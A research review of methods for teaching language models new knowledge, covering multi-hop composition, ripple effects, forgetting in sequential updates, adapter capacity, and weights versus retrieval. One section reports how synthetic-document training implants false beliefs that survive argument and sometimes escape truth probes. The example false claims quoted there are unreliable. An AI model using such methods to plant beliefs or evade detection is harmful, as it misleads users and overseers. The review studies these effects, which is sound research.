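Later experiments also show that knowing the facts isn't enough. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, pretrained models on invented people and tried nine ways of adding text that combined facts. The models learned to answer new combined questions about people who appeared in such text, but never about people who did not, despite 97% accuracy on single facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), accuracy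 on chained questions did rise after fine-tuning, but slowly and to no more than 61%, while recall was nearly perfect within a few passes. Larger models didn't remove the gap, and adding more facts tended to widen it.

Frontier models have become much better at combining facts from pretraining. Greenblatt tested this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) with questions such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium)?" GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out any reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini's prompt included a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave it extra tokens to process before answering. Without the count, it scored 46%. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a later post on the same forum, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about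 four or five hops and suggests that looping may help.

Those tests used facts from the models' pretraining data. Better reasoning over such facts may not extend to facts from a recent fine-tuning run, so repeating Balesni and colleagues' experiment on a model like Astra would be useful.

### When a new fact should change other answers

Changing one fact can require changes to others, which researchers call ripple effects. If a bridge's designer is changed from Reyl to Moran, for example, the bridge should also move from Reyl's list of works to Moran's. The RippleEdits benchmark tests several kinds of ripple effect and is mostly used for knowledge editing. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for AlphaEdit, a leading editing method, on 100 changed facts about well-known subjects. The edited model correctly answered every question that used another name for the subject. It got 48.2% of questions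 that asked for a further fact about the new answer, such as where the bridge's new designer was born, and 21.0% of those about logical consequences. It got none right when the question identified the subject through something else, such as asking who designed the bridge on the harbour road.

Training on many documents changes more of a model's answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained this way treats a false claim as it treats things it learned in pretraining. For each of 24 false claims, they started with a long description of a world in which the claim is true. A generator then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, totaling about 20 million tokens. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained a separate LoRA adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

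One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. The trained models generally used the false claims in such tasks, as did models that had the claim in their prompt. Models edited with AlphaEdit performed poorly.

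To challenge the claim, the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. Models with the claim in their prompt often gave it up, while models trained on it mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude. Longer reasoning made little difference in a test with another model, Qwen3 32B.

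How well a claim survived depended on how plausible it had been to begin with.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Survived challenges, and probes couldn't tell it from a true fact |
| Earlier event | Golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Survived challenges, and escaped the probes in three of five cases |
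| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived challenges, but probes detected it |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way, and probes detected it |

The probes look for a difference between true and false statements. Slocum and colleagues implanted both true and false facts in a smaller Llama model, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising what the model had recently been trained on. The result can be uneven, as with the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, then correctly called it false when asked to find the error in a text.

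With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, training on paraphrases of the description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much worse when they asked about its consequences. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones made almost no difference.

Some of these results are weaker than they look. The false versions of events after the training cutoff were plausible enough that a model not trained on the documents often agreed with them. A model judge graded the answers, and the researchers left out those it found ambiguous. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also warns that a model trained on such documents may be playing a role or may behave differently in another context. Slocum and colleagues tested for role-playing by telling a model without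 this training to pretend a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but dropped the claim when told to examine its reasoning, while the models trained on documents did not drop it.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to get the same firmness without training a separate model for each claim. It trains one model on documents about many claims, putting the relevant claim in the prompt for each document, so that the model might learn to accept whatever its prompt lists as fact. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned the claim when someone argued with it over several turns.

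### Do the generated implications set the limit?

If a model can recall only what its training text states, an update can't teach it any implications beyond those the generator writes out. Yang and colleagues assume this in their mathematical model of EntiGraph, and two findings support it. Coda-Forno and colleagues got no reversed answers unless the model had been trained to predict the name, and Karmim and colleagues got no combined answers about people who had never appeared in combined text. The next-token loss also gives some reason to expect a limit, because it rewards predicting the words in the text, and no training step derives what else must be true.

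But the limit isn't absolute. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, Llama combined invented facts with real ones, although no document had put them together. The identity statements led to reversed answers that weren't in the training data, and Lampinen and colleagues' model made some reversals from related facts after ordinary fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues' models used false claims when writing code and estimating budgets. This is weaker evidence, because the description the documents were based on included some of each claim's implications.

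Models go furthest beyond their training text when they reason in writing. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, models that failed completely when answering at once could combine the same facts once they wrote down the middle step. The bound therefore applies mostly to immediate answers. A thousand facts form nearly 500,000 pairs, but the training text doesn't need to cover them all, because a model that reasons in writing can work out many of the useful combinations when asked. Written reasoning helps less with reversed facts. A model that can't recall Ines Moran when asked about the Calder Bridge has no name to write down as the first step, so a generator should state facts in both directions.

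## What does the update damage, and how much can the weights hold?

Most of the experiments described so far updated a model once and then tested it on the new material. A model in regular use would need repeated updates, and each could cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skills through later training.

### Why a new passage disturbs old ones

Suppose a model has learned that Ines Moran engineered the Calder Bridge. It now trains on a passage about the Marlow Bridge, whose engineer was Otto Lind. Each training step moves the weights θ against the gradient of the new passage's loss:

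θ′ = θ − η∇L_new,

where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on the old passage changes by about

−η ∇L_old · ∇L_new.

The step also lowers the loss on the old passage if the two gradients point in similar directions, but raises it if they point in opposing directions. The training procedure can't detect which is happening because it calculates ∇L_new from the new passage alone. Training on both passages together avoids this problem, since damage to either raises the total loss and later steps can correct it.

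A single weight matrix W shows why similar facts are most at risk. Suppose W turns a vector k, which represents a question, into a vector v, which represents its answer, and that every k has length 1. The smallest change that makes W give the right answer to the new question is

ΔW = (v_new − W k_new) k_newᵀ.

This update also changes the answer to the old question, by (v_new − W k_new)(k_new · k_old). If the two question vectors are perpendicular, k_new · k_old is 0 and the old answer doesn't change. But questions about the engineers of two bridges probably have similar vectors. If k_new · k_old is 0.8, the old answer shifts by 80% of the correction for the new one, and the model may start to name Otto Lind as the engineer of both bridges.

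### From eight passages to a hundred

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on a sequence of eight SQuAD passages. After every update, they repeated the questions about all the earlier passages. Accuracy on those passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. The standard errors range from 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points, so a drop between two tests typically has to reach about 8 points to clearly exceed the noise. SEAL's training didn't reward remembering earlier passages, and the researchers presented this test as a baseline for future work.

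A longer sequence did far more damage. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied SEAL's procedure to 100 passages, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before training the next. The model, the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B, answered 28.2% of the questions correctly before any updates. Its accuracy on a passage averaged 13.7% (standard error 1.7 points) immediately after training on that passage. At the end of the sequence, it scored 1.3% (standard error 1.2 points) on the earlier passages.

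If the model had forgotten only what it learned from the updates, it would have returned to about 28%, so it must also have lost earlier knowledge or the ability to give a usable answer. The 13.7% shows that the accumulated damage also interfered with new learning.

The exact figures depend on the training recipe, which wasn't very effective even without sequential training. One adapter trained on all 100 passages together scored 26.5%, slightly below the floor. But in SEAL's original experiment, joint training on 200 passages raised accuracy by 11 points.

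Wang and colleagues also compared joint and sequential training on long documents, which they split into pieces of 2,048 tokens.

| Training | Documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens | Documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| All pieces together | 39.5% | 41.5% |
| One piece after another | 36.5% | 23.0% |

Sequential training helped with the shorter documents but left the model below its floor on the longer ones. The longer group has only 20 documents, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a drop fits the results on SQuAD.

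### Does learning new facts cause errors about old ones?

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) studied the damage unfamiliar facts do to a model within a single round of fine-tuning. The experiments used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions about facts such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

The researchers first checked which facts the model already knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time recording the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. They took lower accuracy on these questions as a sign that the model was hallucinating more, giving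 false answers in place of facts it had known.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the point of highest accuracy on separate questions, usually after five to ten passes, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and suffered little harm from them. After 50 passes it had learned them all. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% on the test with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes. Between those two points, its accuracy on test questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Long training alone doesn't explain the drop, because a model trained only on well-known facts scored 98.4% on those questions after 50 passes.

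Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and U is the same for unknown facts. Replacing known facts with unknown ones in a tenth of the training set would therefore lower accuracy by about 1.6 points once the model had fitted everything. The formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. For kinds of facts that were absent from the training set, the coefficients shrink to 3.2 and −3.0, so the damage extends to those facts but is weaker.

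These results leave open why the model gives more wrong answers. It might have learned to answer even when it doesn't know, it might have run out of capacity, or the new facts might have disturbed similar old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested these explanations, mainly on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, and set aside other known facts for testing.

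They also tried training only part of the network. A model's attention layers move information between positions in the text, while its feed-forward layers process each position separately.

| Training | Unknown facts | Known facts in the training set | Known facts set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | not included | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
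| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |

Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% early in ordinary training, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Training only the attention layers prevented most of this drop, but the model then learned almost none of the new facts. This method suits teaching a model a task or a style, but not knowledge incorporation.

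To find the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues invented facts about places, giving some places realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others random codes, such as Loc_fcfb42. Forgetting grew sharply with the number of new facts when the names were realistic, but there was almost none with random codes, even after a million new facts. Limited capacity or a tendency to answer whether or not the model knows the answer should have caused damage in both cases, so interference between similar facts is the best explanation. The example with a single weight matrix also predicts this interference.

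Interference may also affect less similar material. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

### Replay and penalties

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old text into the new training data and so puts ∇L_old back into the update. Yang and colleagues mixed general text into their training on the QuALITY articles. But replay mainly protects what it repeats. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, half of the training set was facts the model already knew. The model kept 99% of those but still lost many similar facts that weren't in the training set. A sample of general text should help preserve grammar and common skills, because nearly every page uses them, but it won't contain most individual facts.

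Another approach is to restrict how the weights move. Kaplan and colleagues tried several such methods, including elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes more heavily in weights that seem important for old knowledge. They also tried LoRA adapters of different ranks. Accuracy on the set-aside facts was between 78% and 84% with all of these methods.

Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities worked much better. The researchers trained the model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and continued training with the loss

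L = L_task + λ KL(p_copy ‖ p_model),

with λ set to 1. This kept accuracy on the set-aside facts at 91%, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. It also worked when they trained the model on 15,000 general instructions. Factual accuracy fell by 1.7 points from its peak, compared with 7.4 points in ordinary training, and the model followed instructions slightly better.

This resembles DiSC and the self-distillation fine-tuning of Shenfeld and colleagues, which also keep a model close to its earlier behaviour by matching probabilities. Distillation may also make repeated updates safer. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports only a modest decline on earlier facts and no loss on a broad test of general knowledge after five batches of distilled updates. But five batches are far fewer than 100 updates.

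Zweiger and colleagues suggested null-space editing to reduce the damage from SEAL's updates. This method restricts the weight update ΔW so that ΔW k = 0 for a protected set of inputs k, which leaves the layer's output for them unchanged. AlphaEdit works this way. In *ForgetBench* (2026), which tracks edited facts over a long series of updates, AlphaEdit preserved old facts best but lost much of its accuracy when the questions were reworded. Answering the original question correctly after many updates is therefore weak evidence that the model can still use the fact.

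### Rewards and limits for each update

Zweiger and colleagues also suggested changing SEAL's reward to penalise forgetting, and Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Their model doesn't learn to write better training text. It reads a passage and names up to ten of its 28 layers, and the program trains an adapter on those layers only. In reinforcement learning, the reward for a choice is

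accuracy on the new passage − λ × average loss of accuracy on earlier passages.

The average compares accuracy on each earlier passage with what it was just after the model learned it.

| Method | Accuracy just after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's procedure | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |
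| Chosen layers, λ = 0 | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Chosen layers, λ = 1 | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Rewarding retention added 5.8 points to final accuracy on earlier passages, a difference of almost three standard errors. But always training the last ten layers preserved nearly as much without reinforcement learning, so most of the improvement over SEAL may come from changing fewer layers. By the end, every method was less accurate across the 100 passages than the original model, which hadn't been trained on any of them.

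*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) tests each adapter before merging it. If the adapter would cause more than a set amount of forgetting, the method multiplies it by the largest factor that keeps forgetting within the limit. If even a factor of 0.1 causes too much forgetting, the method rejects the adapter.

With accuracy loss limited to seven percentage points, the model averaged 38.4% on eight SQuAD passages after updating on all of them, compared with 33.5% for the original model. Hoy and Celik describe this as a 40% improvement, but that figure is the sum of the gains on the eight passages, and the average gain is about five points. Their results don't include the same sequence without a limit, so we can't tell from them how much the limit helped. A strict limit on changes in output probabilities left average accuracy 2.5 points below where it began.

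### Changing only a few memory slots

Updates interfere less if they change different weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) applies this idea to a model with a memory layer, a large table of vectors from which each token reads only a few entries. The method trains only the entries that the new text uses often but ordinary pretraining text uses rarely.

Lin and colleagues measured the damage by testing the model on Natural Questions after it had learned new facts. Its F1 fell by 89% of its original value with full fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, although it learned about as many new facts with each method. Sparse memory fine-tuning reduced the damage much more than Wang and colleagues' change to the reward did, although the tests differ. Its main drawback is that it requires a model with a memory layer, which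 most existing models don't have.

*EngramEdit* (2026) also writes new facts into a separate memory and penalises large changes to entries that unrelated text is likely to use. The edited model could still recall edited facts in different wordings after 5,000 edits, made in batches of 100. Those edits were isolated facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works as well for whole passages.

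### Storing gradients instead of applying them

*Retrievable Gradients* goes further and never makes the updates permanent. Su, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrievable Gradients*, calculate the gradient that each passage would produce in a LoRA adapter and save it in a file. When someone asks a question, a search program finds the three most relevant passages and loads their gradients. The adapter's weights for that question are

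θ_q = θ* − α(g₁ + g₂ + g₃),

where θ* is a shared starting point and α sets the size of the step. The model answers without seeing the passages, and the program then restores θ*.

An ordinary gradient mostly makes the passage's exact wording more probable, and applying it made answers worse than using no passage at all. Su and colleagues therefore first train θ* and α on questions with known answers, so that one step on a relevant passage makes the right answer more likely. This training requires differentiating through the update, which SEAL omits.

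Su and colleagues compared their method with continued pretraining as they added more passages. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average F1 on three sets of questions.

| Passages added | Continued pretraining | Retrievable Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 30.7 | 37.7 |
| 5,000 | 31.4 | 39.6 |
| 7,500 | 31.9 | 42.6 |
| 10,000 | 27.8 | 44.1 |

Stored gradients from different passages can't overwrite one another, so adding passages mainly enlarges the set to be searched. Continued pretraining gave worse results after 7,500 passages, but only on two of the three tests.

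The comparison favours Retrievable Gradients in other ways. On a larger sample of the same questions, the original model averaged 34.2 without any documents, so continued pretraining was probably harmful from the start. Continued pretraining also used the plain passages, which teach little even when the model forgets nothing. Retrievable Gradients, meanwhile, had trained on questions from the same datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning on such questions, with no documents, gave 36.9, close to the score Retrievable Gradients reached with 2,500 passages. Its later rise to 44.1 is better evidence that the stored gradients supply facts.

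Interference can still occur within a single question. Accuracy rose when Su and colleagues increased the number of gradients from one to three, then fell as they added more, probably because less relevant passages began to affect the answer. Storing each gradient takes a few hundred kilobytes for a model with 1 billion weights, while the passage has at most 200 tokens, or about one kilobyte of text. The method also needs new training for a new field, since a starting point trained on general questions gave little or no benefit in law and medicine.

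### How much fits in an adapter?

A model could also fail to retain documents because its weights have no room left. In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated how much weights can hold by training models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 times. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight.

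SEAL's rank-32 adapter has 32 × (rows + columns) numbers for each matrix it modifies. If it modifies all seven large matrices in each of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, it has about 80.7 million numbers. At the estimated 2 bits per number, it could hold roughly 161 million bits, or about 20 megabytes.

The better a model already predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text. Qwen's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so specifying a token without using the model's predictions takes log₂(152,000), or about 17.2 bits. If the model's average loss on the text is 2.5 nats per token, storing the text word for word takes only 2.5/ln 2, or about 3.6 bits per token.

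| Text | Tokens | Share of the adapter's capacity at 17.2 bits per token | Share at 3.6 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SQuAD passage | 150 | 0.002% | 0.0003% |
| 200 SQuAD passages | 30,000 | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| The QuALITY articles | 1.3 million | 14% | 3% |
| A corpus about the size of English Wikipedia | 6 billion | 640 times | 134 times |

The estimates come from models trained from scratch, and an adapter trained for ten passes may store much less per parameter. But even with a hundredth of the assumed capacity, it could hold more than 600 SQuAD passages word for word. Merging an adapter adds no capacity, because W + BA has the same number of entries as W. The merged model must store new facts in weights that already store old ones. Kaplan and colleagues' million random codes suggest that a pretrained model still has plenty of room, since choosing one of 256 places for each code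 takes only 8 million bits.

Capacity is therefore very unlikely to explain why SEAL answered only 47.0% of questions about single passages, since the adapter had room for thousands of times as much text. Capacity also doesn't explain the collapse after 100 passages, which together would fill less than 0.2% of one adapter. Tang and colleagues reached 91.3% on SEAL's 200 passages by generating more varied text for the same base model, which is strong evidence that the training signal was the limit. In one-off updates, training on that signal didn't store the facts in a form the model could use, and in sequential updates it also did nothing to preserve earlier facts.

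The same applies to SHINE, whose accuracy fell as documents grew to 2,000 tokens. Its rank-8 adapters have about 22 million numbers, which could hold more than a thousand times that much text at 2 bits per number. The limit is more likely to be the hypernetwork's ability to write a long document into the adapters than the adapters' size.

Capacity would matter for a corpus the size of Wikipedia. At 3.6 bits per token, storing it word for word would take about 22 billion bits, more than the 15 billion that all of Qwen2.5-7B's weights could hold at 2 bits each. Storing only the facts would take much less space, but a rank-32 adapter would probably still be too small, even with ideal training text.

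## When is it better to store a document in weights than to look it up?

Someone who wants a model to answer questions about a collection of documents can use retrieval instead of training the model on them. Supporters of retrieval point out that a model usually answers more accurately with the right passage in front of it. Retrieval is also easy to keep current, because adding, replacing or deleting a file requires no training. And because the system records the passages it puts in the prompt, it can show them to the user as the source of an answer.

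Researchers who prefer to store documents in weights accept much of this. *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection* (2026) describes retrieval as easy to update, but notes that it requires searching and processing long prompts for every question. Searches can also return the wrong passages. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) adds that the model has to detect when it needs to look something up, and often fails to when it has learned just enough to give a confident wrong answer. That objection doesn't apply to systems that search on every question.

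Lampinen and colleagues found that models often reason better about documents in their prompts than about documents they have trained on. This casts doubt on another argument in *From Memorization to Absorption*, that a model can't properly reason about facts outside its weights. The case for weights is stronger for questions about a whole collection. Suppose an archive describes 300 bridges and someone asks which engineer designed the most. Eight retrieved passages can't answer this, while a model trained on the archive has at least seen every bridge. But the model would still have to recall and count them all, and models are bad at combining separately learned facts unless they reason in writing.

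### An early result in retrieval's favour

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia passages. The researchers fine-tuned three models on the passages, either in the original wording or with ten paraphrases of each, and also tested the models with retrieval.

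| Model | No update | Original passages | With paraphrases | Retrieval | Retrieval and paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |

Retrieval did much better than fine-tuning, and fine-tuning the model before using it with retrieval made the results worse. But the test suited retrieval unusually well. GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage and made it specific enough to stand alone, so the search had one clear passage to find. The fine-tuning also used very little generated text by later standards, and accuracy was still rising with each added paraphrase.

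Retrieval's lead was smaller on existing exam questions, which were not written from the stored passages. Mistral's accuracy on anatomy, without worked examples, was 55.6% before any update, 57.0% after fine-tuning and 68.1% with retrieval. On chemistry, the three scores were 47.0%, 49.0% and 50.0%. Retrieval also needed tuning, because Mistral's anatomy score varied from 61.5% to 68.1% with the number of passages in the prompt, and Ovadia and colleagues found no number that worked best across models and subjects.

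### Mixing questions with documents

Later methods such as EntiGraph and Active Reading generated far more text, but Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found that these also fell short of retrieval when used alone. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on up to 700 million tokens about the QuALITY articles, using paraphrases, EntiGraph, Active Reading, or questions with answers. Accuracy levelled off with all four methods, even when a 70-billion-weight model wrote the text, and stayed about three percentage points (4.6% in relative terms) below retrieval.

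When the 8-billion-weight model wrote its own training text, it learned more per token from questions and answers than from any of the documents it wrote. Lin and colleagues had found the opposite with Active Reading. Han and colleagues suspect the results differ because their own answers included a short explanation. Their model did poorly when they left it out. Using the larger generator barely helped with questions and answers, but it raised accuracy with documents by 4.5% on average.

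Han and colleagues therefore trained the model on equal amounts of questions and Active Reading documents. Accuracy no longer levelled off, and at 700 million tokens it reached 67.0%, compared with 65.3% for retrieval. They think the model mainly learns facts from documents, while from questions it also learns how to recall them. To test this, they combined documents about QuALITY with questions about LongHealth, an unrelated set of medical records. The model learned more from this mixture than from the QuALITY documents alone, so part of what it learns from questions carries over between subjects, though questions about QuALITY worked better still.

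They then made the documents more varied with a method they call focal rewriting. The prompt for each document includes a generated question and an instruction to focus on it. For the bridge passage, one document might focus on what destroyed the eastern span and another on Ines Moran's earlier work. This raised accuracy to 68.2%, which is 2.9 percentage points above retrieval (a 4.4% relative improvement).

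The researchers repeated the comparison with Qwen3 8B and with two other collections, LongHealth and the financial filings in FinanceBench.

| Test | Model | Retrieval | Trained, no retrieval | Trained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY | Qwen | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth | Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth | Qwen | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
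| FinanceBench | Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training alone beat retrieval in five of the six settings, with an average relative gain of 2.6% across all six. Most of these wins are too small to be convincing individually. On LongHealth's 400 questions, training led by about five questions with Llama and 12 with Qwen. On FinanceBench's 150, it led by about seven with Llama and trailed by five with Qwen. Its lead with Llama on QuALITY is much more convincing, at more than 130 of 4,609 questions. The table is good evidence that training can match retrieval on these collections, but weaker evidence that it is generally better.

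### How strong was the retrieval baseline?

The search was strong, and few commercial systems would use more computation to find passages. An embedding model with 8 billion weights found the 128 chunks of text closest to the question, and a second model of the same size, called a reranker, selected the best eight.

The model that read those chunks was the weaker part of the retrieval system, because it was the original model with no extra training. The trained model had practised on many questions, and the LongHealth experiment shows that such practice helps even on another subject. A fairer comparison would also train the retrieval system's model, using questions from a different collection. Han and colleagues kept the best result from two or three learning rates for each trained model, which also slightly favours training.

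The retrieval system could also have used more of each article. QuALITY articles average about 6,000 tokens, which fits easily in the prompt, while eight chunks may omit something a question depends on. GPT-4 scored 86.1% in Yang's experiments when it had the articles. An 8-billion-weight model would probably score lower, but giving it the whole article would better test what looking up can achieve.

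Adding retrieval also improved the trained model in all six settings, by 1.5 to 9.1 points. The passages must therefore have supplied something the model couldn't reliably recall, even after training on hundreds of millions of tokens.

A test on a much larger collection had mixed results. *RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used about 170,000 Chinese news documents from June and July 2025 and their English translations. RING copies the model's feed-forward layers and trains the copy on the documents. A small router chooses between the copy and the original for each token. The model then learns to write out a relevant passage from memory before answering. Reinforcement learning rewards it for recalling the right passage and for answering correctly.

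| Method | 8B, English | 8B, Chinese | 14B, English | 14B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 6.8% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 26.9% | 27.1% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Retrieval, one document | 33.8% | 35.3% | 31.8% | 33.3% |
| Retrieval, three reranked documents | 39.5% | 41.1% | 38.3% | 39.8% |
| RING | 35.1% | 32.4% | 41.2% | 37.9% |

RING beat simple retrieval in three of the four settings but beat the reranked system in only one. Part of that win comes from an unexpectedly low baseline. Retrieval scored lower with the 14-billion-parameter model than with the smaller one, although a larger model should be at least as good at reading a news article.

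Xu and colleagues also report that the 8-billion-weight version of RING produced its first token in 0.40 seconds in English, compared with 4.05 seconds for the reranked system. But RING writes out the recalled passage, which can run to about 200 tokens, before it answers, so its speed advantage in reaching an answer is smaller than tenfold.

### How many questions repay the training?

Training takes a lot of compute once, but then each question takes less. We can roughly estimate the break-even point from Han and colleagues' figures. QuALITY has 265 articles of about 6,000 tokens each, or 1.59 million tokens. For a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, they estimate that matching retrieval takes 102 times as many synthetic tokens, or about 162 million.

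They approximate the number of arithmetic operations as

C ≈ 2MD + 6ND,

where M is the number of weights in the generator, N the number in the model being trained, and D the number of synthetic tokens. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on one takes about six. Their formula counts one pass over the text, but their training made two, so the second term should be 12ND. With a 70-billion-weight generator, this gives

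- 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (162 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to write the text
- 12 × (14 × 10⁹) × (162 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train on it

for a total of about 5.0 × 10¹⁹.

The computation saved on each question depends on what the training replaces. Suppose each retrieved chunk has 512 tokens, answers are equally long with and without retrieval, and reading a token takes two operations per weight. Reading eight chunks then takes the 14-billion-weight model about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations. Reranking takes many more, because an 8-billion-weight model has to read all 128 candidates.

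| What the model no longer needs for each question | Operations saved | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Eight chunks, found without a reranker | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 440,000 |
| One whole article | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 300,000 |
| Eight chunks, chosen by the reranker from 128 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 43,000 |
| A prompt of 248,000 tokens | 6.9 × 10¹⁵ | 7,200 |

The last row uses a prompt length from *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), which compared retrieval with putting a very long context in the prompt. Retrieval needed about 8,500 tokens per question. The long prompts cost an average of 12 cents per question across two models, more than ten times as much as retrieval, though the comparison left out some of the cost of searching. Storing a document in weights and retrieving it therefore both look most attractive when the alternative is a very long prompt.

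At 1,000 questions a day, training would pay for itself in about six weeks compared with the reranked system, or in more than a year compared with the cheaper search. For QuALITY's 4,609 questions alone, the savings would be far less than the cost of training in every row of the table.

The estimate probably makes training look better than it is. Processors handle the tokens of a prompt in parallel but generate new ones in sequence, so a generated token usually takes more processor time than this count implies. The generator also has to read the source article, which the formula omits. The figure of 102 comes from extending a fitted curve beyond 88 million tokens, the largest amount used in that experiment. Services can also store the processed form of a long prompt that many questions share, which reduces the saving in the last row.

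Smaller models need many more questions to break even. Han and colleagues estimate that a 1.7-billion-weight model needs 813 synthetic tokens for every token of the original text. Under the same assumptions, it would take about 15 million questions to offset the training if the alternative were retrieving eight chunks without a reranker. The small model needs more text to learn the articles, and it saves less on each question because reading a prompt already takes little compute.

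All these figures assume the documents stay the same. If a company had to retrain the model every month to keep it current, it would have to reach the break-even number every month.

### Correcting, deleting and citing

Suppose the archive discovers that the Calder Bridge opened in 1932, not 1931. With retrieval, someone corrects the passage and updates the search index, and the next answer uses the new date. A trained model is harder to correct because the generator has restated the passage perhaps a hundred times. Some of those texts give the year, while others give facts that depend on it, such as the bridge's age when it lost its eastern span.

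The most reliable fix is to return to a copy of the model from before the training, regenerate the affected text and train again. Further training on the corrected date takes less compute, but the model may still give answers that follow from the old date. Editing the single fact has the same weakness, as AlphaEdit's score of 21.0% on logical consequences shows. Deletion is harder to verify than correction because a model that no longer gives a fact in answer to one question may still give it in answer to another. This matters if the fact is someone's personal information.

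Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method, RING, needs more training whenever the collection changes, so they recommend it for fairly stable collections. They also warn that storing information in weights can make it harder to trace or remove.

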